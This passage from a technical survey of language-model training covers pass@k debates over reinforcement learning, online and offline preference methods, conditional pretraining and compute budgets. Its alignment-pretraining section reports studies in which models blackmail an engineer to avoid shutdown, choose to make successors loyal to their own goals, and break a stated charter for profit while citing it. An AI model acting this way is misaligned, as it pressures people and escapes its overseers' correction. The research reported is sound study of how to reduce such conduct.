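*LIMA* (2023) turned this view of feedback into a general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. *LIMA* fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA with supervised learning on 1,000 varied prompts and answers written in a consistent, helpful style, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on answering questions from scientific literature, people judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

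That is an impressive result for 1,000 examples, although people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. But it doesn't show that a million examples, or examples of a different kind, would have added nothing. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such studies show that superficial methods work to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial.

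The hypothesis is also vague about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) identifies three kinds of evidence offered for it: researchers have adapted models to complex tasks with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt and no training. A method can be superficial in only one of these senses. For example, training on a thousand examples uses little data but can change every parameter in a model.

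Some of the best evidence against the strong form of the claim comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a paper better known for arguing that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved clearly more problems than its base model, whether each model had one attempt or many. The training was ordinary next-token prediction, as in LIMA, but the example answers contained reasoning that the base model rarely or never produced. Training after pretraining can therefore add ability when it brings in material from a stronger source. Reinforcement learning has no such source, because the policy learns only from its own answers.

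### One attempt or hundreds

Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their argument that it selects among existing skills has four premises:

- A model is able to solve a problem if it finds a valid solution within a realistic number of attempts.
- RLVR makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt.
- With enough attempts, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model.
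- The base model's successes are mostly real solutions and not lucky guesses.

If all four are true, RLVR has made existing solutions more likely without making more problems solvable.

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The table gives this probability for three problems before and after training.

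| Chance per attempt, before → after | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 60% | 5% → 60% | 40% → over 99.9% | 99.4% → over 99.9% |
| 2% → 0.01% | 2% → 0.01% | 18% → 0.1% | 87% → 1% |
| 0.001% → 60% | 0.001% → 60% | 0.01% → over 99.9% | 0.1% → over 99.9% |

On the first problem, a user who asks once would think the model had learned something new. With 100 attempts, the difference almost disappears because the base model also almost always finds the answer at least once. On the second problem, the base model can overtake the trained one because training has made the right answer so rare that even 100 attempts seldom produce it. On the third problem, the gain remains at 100 attempts, as we would expect if training had added a new skill.

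Yue and colleagues found mostly the first two patterns. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
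| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the success rate on single attempts (pass@1) but barely changed the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256). The range of problems it could solve narrowed mostly later. Between steps 300 and 450, pass@1 rose by almost 9 points on the training problems but by only about 1 point on new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by 2.7 points. By then the model had been through the same 2,000 problems nearly 29 times, so some of the narrowing may be due to repetition. Narrowing also isn't inevitable, since one of the six algorithms compared, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model on pass@256 in all three sets.

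The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 given many attempts. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score in mathematics, where only the final answer counts. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such school word problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, which adds support because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. The team also found that the base model gave a high probability to solutions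 written by the trained model, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

This pattern is unsurprising because under RLVR the model learns about a problem only when some of its attempts succeed. With the eight attempts per problem used in this experiment, a solution with a 5% chance per attempt appears at least once in about a third of the groups of eight, and one with a 0.001% chance appears in about one group in 12,500. Even the selection among existing solutions was far from complete, since with all six algorithms the trained model's pass@1 on new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

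### Is a more reliable model a more skilled one?

The first premise, that a model has a skill if the skill shows up in enough attempts, is the most open to dispute. Random typing would also solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, from 128 to 1,024. But whether a model counts as having a skill can then depend on the length of the problem.

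Selecting among a model's existing skills can let it complete proofs that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the whole proof in 0.003% of attempts, so it will almost always fail even with 100 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the proof in 37% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 100. By the pass@k test it has gained a new skill, although training only made it more likely to take the correct steps it already took most of the time.

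The choice of tests also matters. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of competition mathematics and programming, so a base model has had ample opportunity to learn the solutions. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, which tests tool-using agents, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained with reinforcement learning found solutions that were absent from the base model. However, nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining corpus of a commercial or open model, so it is hard to say which skills were new.

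### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty by creating the whole corpus themselves. A program generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and set them in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, so any longer problem was new to it. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

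They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems with up to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they used. This matches the results of Yue and colleagues. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in that training range and which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts.

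Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked because the base model could still solve some of them if it had enough attempts. Problems it had already mastered offered nothing new to learn, and problems with 17 or more operations produced too few successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call the range in between the edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves in many, and choosing new ones as it improves. Reinforcement learning therefore started from solutions the base model could already find and extended its ability beyond them.

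A second experiment tested whether skills carry over to a new context. The pretraining corpus included problems of all lengths in one context but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second context was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second context, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Its correct solutions to the longer problems often had a different structure from those it had seen in the first context, so it wasn't just copying them with new nouns.

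Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which was further next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while giving it 80% worked better on longer problems.

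These results explain much of the disagreement, at least for problems that consist of many small steps of the same kind. But the model was tiny and had been trained only on word problems. In a large model, few skills have such clear boundaries, and a developer can't easily tell whether a subject made up 0.1% or 1% of the relevant pretraining text.

### Predicting the gain from the base model

A developer can still test the base model before paying for reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) measured how often a model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each part of the task separately. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451.

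Qu used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models one or both of two operations, F and G. Qu also gave some of the models 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which gave a reward only when every step was correct.

| Model | Supervised training | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
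| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, G and 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, G and 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Qwen3 could perform both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never received a reward. After 100 examples of combinations, it occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. After 300 examples, it could already solve most problems, and reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1, the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe.

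Gemma's success rate rose from zero to almost half, which appears to contradict this. But Qu checked its attempts at the 2,000 training problems and found that it had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough for reinforcement learning to work, even though the usual measurement, pass@64 on a separate set of test problems, had shown zero. Pass@k is therefore a poor guide to the limits of a model's abilities, because a skill can be too rare to appear in any normal test and still be common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

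The frequency of complete solutions was therefore the more useful measurement, provided it was taken on the training problems. Qu did not establish that testing the parts separately improves the prediction. The model in the fourth row failed almost every isolated test of G, yet it used G correctly in some of its solutions.

### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new skills in a model's internal activity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks this activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a plus sign or the start of a new paragraph. The team trained one autoencoder on the activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at every stage of a GRPO training run on mathematics, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout.

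Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly near the model's output. Those that grew stronger marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of new steps, while those that grew weaker included features for the units and objects in the problem. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity as it answered, without training it. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Overall, they estimate that this technique recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

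Most of this gain came from better formatting. The original model put its answer in the required format only 9.2% of the time, and a strict grader marked the rest wrong even if the number was right. When the team ignored format, training changed the number of correct answers much less. Formatting may also have inflated the early gains measured by Yue and colleagues, who gave their base models no solved examples and noted that the answers were often badly formatted. On MATH500, pass@1 rose by 40 points in the first 150 steps and by only 2 in the next 300.

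When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format of the answers. They also found a set of features that the model needed for arithmetic reasoning, because removing them sharply reduced accuracy. Adding those features to the original model recovered little of the gain, so reasoning evidently depends on more than activating them.

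To see whether the trained model had solved anything new, the team took 29 school word problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had a 23.5% chance of solving them on a single attempt. It had missed them by chance, and harder problems would have been a better test.

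Other work that Hu and colleagues survey supports the same conclusion. Base models already contain internal signals for backtracking from a mistake, and reinforcement learning seems to teach them when to use such abilities. One analysis found that training on example solutions created many new attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) that contributed to reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. This is consistent with the finding that training on a stronger model's solutions can add skills that training on a model's own attempts does not.

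### How far this applies to human preferences

Among these experiments, only InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used human preferences. People also judged LIMA's answers, but LIMA was trained on example answers without a reward. Yue, Zhang, Qu, Du and their colleagues all used verifiable rewards, so their results provide little direct evidence about RLHF.

Human preferences might take a model further from its starting point. Qwen3 never earned a reward for combining F and G, but an annotator can always choose the less bad of two essays, so a policy can improve even if it has never written a good one. After several rounds with fresh comparisons, it might write essays that the original model would not have produced in thousands of attempts.

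The KL penalty and over-optimisation both limit how far the policy can usefully move. The results from InstructGPT look mostly like selection, since feedback changed which of GPT-3's abilities appeared in response to a request but did not raise the small model's test scores towards those of the large one. Hou and colleagues found that using a reward model to choose among a policy's answers could give better results than using it to train the policy with PPO. This also fits the selection view, although their rewards covered mathematics and code as well as chat.

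Pass@k can't settle the question for essays or advice, because people would have to read every answer. Before buying comparisons, a developer could run a small version of this test by having an expert read 50 of the model's answers to each of a few typical prompts. If some answers are good, preference training can select for them. If all of them lack the same fact, ranking them won't supply it, and the developer needs text or example answers that contain it. If the facts are there but every answer is badly argued, comparisons might still improve the model step by step, but none of these experiments measured how far that process can go.

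## Training that mixes fixed data with feedback

Preference training can improve a model step by step only if the comparisons are updated to reflect what the model currently writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) in its usual form does not do this, because it uses a fixed set of comparisons. Developers also combine fixed data with feedback by adding judgments to the pretraining corpus, or by starting reinforcement learning before pretraining has finished.

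### Why old comparisons lose their value

Suppose annotators compared two answers to "Why does bread rise?" and preferred the one that mentioned yeast. The current model always mentions yeast but sometimes says that yeast gives off oxygen. Neither of those answers contains that mistake, so training on the old comparison can't correct it.

The loss creates a second problem. DPO and its relatives train the policy to widen a margin between the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$:

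$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose training makes the chosen answer 20 times less likely and the rejected one 20,000 times less likely. The margin rises from 0 to ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which looks like progress. But the probability both answers lost has gone to other answers that nobody has compared. If the policy generated new answers during training, it would soon produce some of these, and a judge could give the bad ones low scores.

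Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured how much fresh answers help. They used four public sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferences were simulated, because an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair and later judged the results. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the pairs. The online method used the same pairs to fit a smaller preference model, which then judged fresh answers from the policy as it trained. Both methods used IPO, a loss related to DPO, and the online method received no extra labels from the large model.

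At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The team had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning is an unlikely cause. They tested five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers are more varied | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Arena votes |
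| The stored answers are too poor | Replace them with answers from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| The offline policy is worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little relation between the two |
| The loss is at fault | Imitate the winning answers instead | Gap remained, except on Arena votes |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly but didn't close |

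The shuffling test is the most informative because it changes only the order of the saved pairs. Replaying them in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so any difference after shuffling must come from the order. A pair is most useful while the policy still writes answers like those in it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't need to come from the latest version of the policy.

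In the ranking test, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies did no better than chance on the same pairs, yet they wrote better answers. The stored winning answers also became less likely in every run, most in the offline runs, as in the example above.

Some of these explanations are partly right. When the policy simply imitated winning answers, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety mattered with that loss. Variety also seemed to matter more for larger policies. Offline training with IPO improved most when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model that the policy started from. Pairs of better answers from two much later policies helped little.

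Later results suggest that using fresh answers matters more than the choice of algorithm. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that DPO performed about as well as GRPO in earlier work once it also used fresh answers. However, Tang and colleagues cite work by Tajwar and others in which fresh answers brought no clear gain when the stored data already included the kind of answer that the reward model scored highest. Tang's team also did not count compute, and the online method uses extra compute to fit another model and generate every answer it learns from.

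### Repeated rounds of collection

Many developers compromise by collecting comparisons in batches. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between the answers in place of annotators. The team then fitted a new, much smaller reward model and optimised a policy against it.

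Reward models trained on the pooled comparisons from all four rounds gave the best results. Using only the latest batch gave somewhat worse results, but still better than stopping after the first round, even though each reward model in these two setups learned from the same number of comparisons. New comparisons were therefore more useful than old ones, but keeping the old ones improved results further.

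The safest starting point for each round was the SFT model, trained against the improved reward model. A policy that continued from its previous version over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its answers had become too uniform. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights worked better than continuing, especially with larger reward models, but not as well as restarting from the SFT model.

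This is a reason to doubt that repeated feedback will take a model far beyond anything it could write at the start. Going back to the SFT model discards the policy's progress and keeps only what the reward model has learned. Cursor does build each version of its coding model on the last, but it has real users and tests every version before release. The policy in these simulations was also tiny, and a larger one might recover more easily.

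### Putting judgments into the corpus

Another approach, called conditional training, is to judge text before the model trains on it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score every sentence in a corpus and insert a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. In a forum post, "The bus leaves at nine" would get the "good" marker and "Only an idiot would miss it" the "bad" one. The model then learned to predict both the text and the markers with the ordinary pretraining loss. To get an answer, the user's software starts the text with the "good" marker.

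The arithmetic shows how it differs from RLHF. A model that had learned the marked corpus perfectly would write text *x* after the "good" marker with probability

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

If every text is clearly good or bad, conditional training removes the bad texts and scales up the probabilities of the rest equally. RLHF multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a higher-scoring text always gains probability relative to a lower-scoring one. Conditional training gives no extra weight to text far above the threshold, which leaves much less room for over-optimisation but also means it can't push the model beyond the good text in the corpus.

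The team trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In the main test, a classifier estimated the probability that a model's text was toxic. The average estimate was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Deleting bad documents also worked well, but it made the models less capable on two of the three tasks. Conditional training let the model learn facts and grammar from an abusive page without learning to imitate its abusive language.

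Korbak and colleagues then pretrained models in the usual way and added the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of the tokens. On a second task, avoiding personal details such as names and telephone numbers, the scores (lower is better) were 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. After ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, the model with markers throughout did about as badly as a model with late markers had done after one round.

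The experiment doesn't separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback, because the model with markers throughout was also trained on far more marked text. It also doesn't include a working version of RLHF, because the team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out when the results weren't competitive. Despite the paper's title, programs rather than people supplied all the scores. The same programs graded the finished models, so any fault they couldn't detect wouldn't have appeared in the results. Conditional training also did worse than ordinary pretraining on a test of writing working code.

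*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with harmful text removed or rephrased from 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through the pretraining tokens. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% often produced more robust models than starting immediately, particularly after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting immediately worked better when the sampling method steered the model towards safe text.

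Labelling training documents by quality can also make a model more capable. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each document. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on only the specialised mathematics and code. Its average test score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for a model trained the same way without labels. The labels raised the score on GSM8K's school word problems from 35.8 to 50.2, but on MMLU only from 40.4 to 42.7.

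In further training on mathematics and code, labels let a model reach the same scores with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used to rate the documents. But a model trained with labels outperformed one trained without them only when the prompt also included a label. The model apparently learned little extra mathematics from the labels. They let the user ask for the best of what it had learned, which is again selection, though the developer had prepared for it during pretraining. Replacing the labels with written critiques raised scores by another 2.6 points on average. A model produced all the ratings, so the results concern simulated judgments.

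### Documents about how a model should behave

Developers can also train the model on text that describes the behaviour they want. They usually teach such behaviour with feedback, but this method involves none, because nobody judges the model's answers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied what the corpus contained about AI. They tested the models on thousands of two-option questions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic articles and stories in which AIs behave well, which made up about 1% of the corpus, lowered it to 9%.

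The team had written these documents around the test questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on other questions that had no matching documents. Much of the difference remained after SFT and DPO. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on the added documents.

Adding these documents early made little difference here. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of them over the whole of pretraining led to a rate of 13.2% after SFT and DPO (without the extra prompt), while adding only 500 million tokens in the last 1% of training led to 15.2%. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model. The documents lowered average scores on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 points. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting autonomously.

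Anthropic has used similar documents on its production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down in a fictional scenario. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chat, and that when the model had to act as an agent with tools, it drew on pretraining text about AIs, including science fiction.

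In one study, researchers continued training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, mixed with stories about AIs that act well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on the documents rewritten as questions and answers taught the constitution's contents less well. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

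Ordinary example answers could do even better when they included reasons, and their quality mattered far more than their number. Fine-tuning on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the model declined to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests, cut the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of careful advice to users facing their own dilemmas cut it to about 1%. Without the step in which Claude rewrote this advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

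Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such documents can easily lose their influence. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter called for was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of the documents and still endorsed the charter when asked.

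The documents' effect also carried over only partly to rules that the examples didn't cover. The largest model followed these rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The documents raised a 26-billion-parameter model's rate of following the charter by 34 points with SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same task. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the profitable crew.

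These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the conduct the documents described. Documents seem to work best where later training is consistent with them or doesn't cover the situation. They give little protection against feedback that rewards something else, such as flattery. Baines and colleagues used a fictional setting and much less fine-tuning than a commercial model receives, and they note that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

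### Reinforcement learning on an unfinished model

In all these methods, the model still learns from text that somebody else wrote. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model can learn from its own answers. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained the copies on mathematics using GRPO with a verifiable reward, SFT on worked solutions, or SFT followed by GRPO.

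Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of this size. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though it gave the model no worked solutions. It barely changed scores outside mathematics, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

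Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, success depended on the random seed. Some runs never improved, and the figures above come from runs that did. Reinforcement learning was also less effective on the competition problems in MATH. A model four times as large scored higher on them but gained no more from reinforcement learning, whereas adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the 1-billion-parameter model's corpus increased the gain substantially. Even the original corpus was 20% mathematics, far more than a normal web corpus, so a typical base model might need to train on much more text before reinforcement learning worked.

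The study also offers evidence on whether RLVR adds skill. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished model raised both. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing, perhaps because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions. But the test allowed only 32 attempts, and a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would usually fail in 32 attempts and succeed in 256. Some of the apparent new skill could be skill the unfinished model already had, which more attempts would have revealed.

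Another experiment used both kinds of training at once. Each step applied the average of two updates, one calculated from worked solutions and the other from rewards. This produced the highest pass@32 of any method tested with one worked solution per problem, and it preserved general abilities. Pass@1 was lower than with either method alone, which is a drawback for people who ask only once.

### Rewards taken from the corpus

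Mathematics problems with known answers are scarce compared with ordinary text, so several methods derive rewards from the corpus. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token, then receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same idea to whole passages, comparing the model's prediction with the real continuation.

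*RLP* (2025) describes a graded reward. With *c* for the reasoning and $x_t$ for the next token, the reward is

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without reasoning. Suppose the text reads "17 × 6 = 102". If the copy gives "102" a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.8 after reasoning, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the reasoning makes the right token less likely, the reward is negative. A surname in a news story is nearly impossible to guess, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. The graded reward is still positive if reasoning raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002.

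These rewards need no annotators and can use almost any text, but they take a lot of compute. A model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each prediction has to generate all of them to learn from one position in the text, whereas ordinary pretraining learns from every position in a single pass. These rewards also train the model to predict whatever the author wrote next, even if it is false or abusive, so they can't replace human preferences.

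Tan and colleagues at Meta used a second model, an already trained chatbot, to supply preferences during training. They split the corpus into 128-token pieces, and for each piece the chatbot compares the original text, its own rewrite and several continuations by the model in training. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the best version to the worst. At first the model learns mostly from the original and rewritten text, because its own continuations are too poor to be chosen as best until later in training.

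They tested this mainly by further training a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was already pretrained. Its text beat that of a model given ordinary pretraining in up to 86.3% of comparisons, and its factuality score was 36.2% higher in relative terms. When they trained the same model from scratch, its win rate rose by 31.1 points. A far stronger model, with 8 or 120 billion parameters, did the judging and rewriting, so part of the gain must come from imitating that model's text. The baseline also had only ordinary pretraining, so the results don't show whether RLHF afterwards would have closed the gap.

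### Is the usual order necessary?

Some training on fixed data has to come before reinforcement learning, which needs a model that sometimes succeeds. The failed runs by Bansal and colleagues show this. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also shows it, in models trained on chess that gained little from reinforcement learning when it began too early. Similarly, an annotator comparing two answers from a barely trained model could judge only which was less garbled.

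The sharp boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning looks more like a habit than a necessity. Reinforcement learning can work long before pretraining would normally end, and next-token training can continue after feedback begins, as when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The chess study also suggests that alternating between the two might work better than switching once, though it did not test this.

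Keeping pretraining and feedback in separate stages has practical advantages. A developer can pretrain one base model and then try ten reward models on it. If judgments are part of the corpus, a developer who later changes the definition of a good answer may need to repeat some of the pretraining. That favours adding documents and labels late in pretraining, where Tice and colleagues found most of the benefit. None of these early-feedback experiments had people judge the model's answers during pretraining, and the unfinished models that Bansal and colleagues trained had at most 4 billion parameters. The best time to begin training a large model on human preferences is still unknown.

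## How to divide a training budget between text and feedback

Reinforcement learning can begin well before pretraining would normally end, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose when to switch. Stopping pretraining early leaves more compute for feedback but means that feedback training starts from a weaker model. The best split depends on how much additional compute in each stage would improve the model, and on whether extra pretraining also makes feedback more effective.

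### What developers have spent

At first, reinforcement learning took so little compute that developers hardly had to choose between it and pretraining. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report 3.75%, or 100,000 GPU-hours, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. They also report that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

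In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, which suggests that xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord thought at the time that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it.

These percentages understate the cost of human labels. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have cost about $200,000, while the six-week annotation contract that Lambert calls one of the smaller ones cost $500,000. Annotation may therefore be the largest expense when training on human preferences, whereas with verifiable rewards a developer mostly has to decide how to allocate compute.

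### How far reinforcement learning goes on its own

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long run from its early stages, as developers already do in pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_C$ is the share of held-out problems the model solves after *C* units of reinforcement learning compute, and $R_0$ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling on that share. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. (*A* and *B* are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law.) If *B* is 1, the model has made 50% of the gain at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase adds only 8% of the total gain.

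The main test trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Extra compute meant more passes over the same roughly 53,000 problems, so the curve's ceiling is specific to that model and set of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling.

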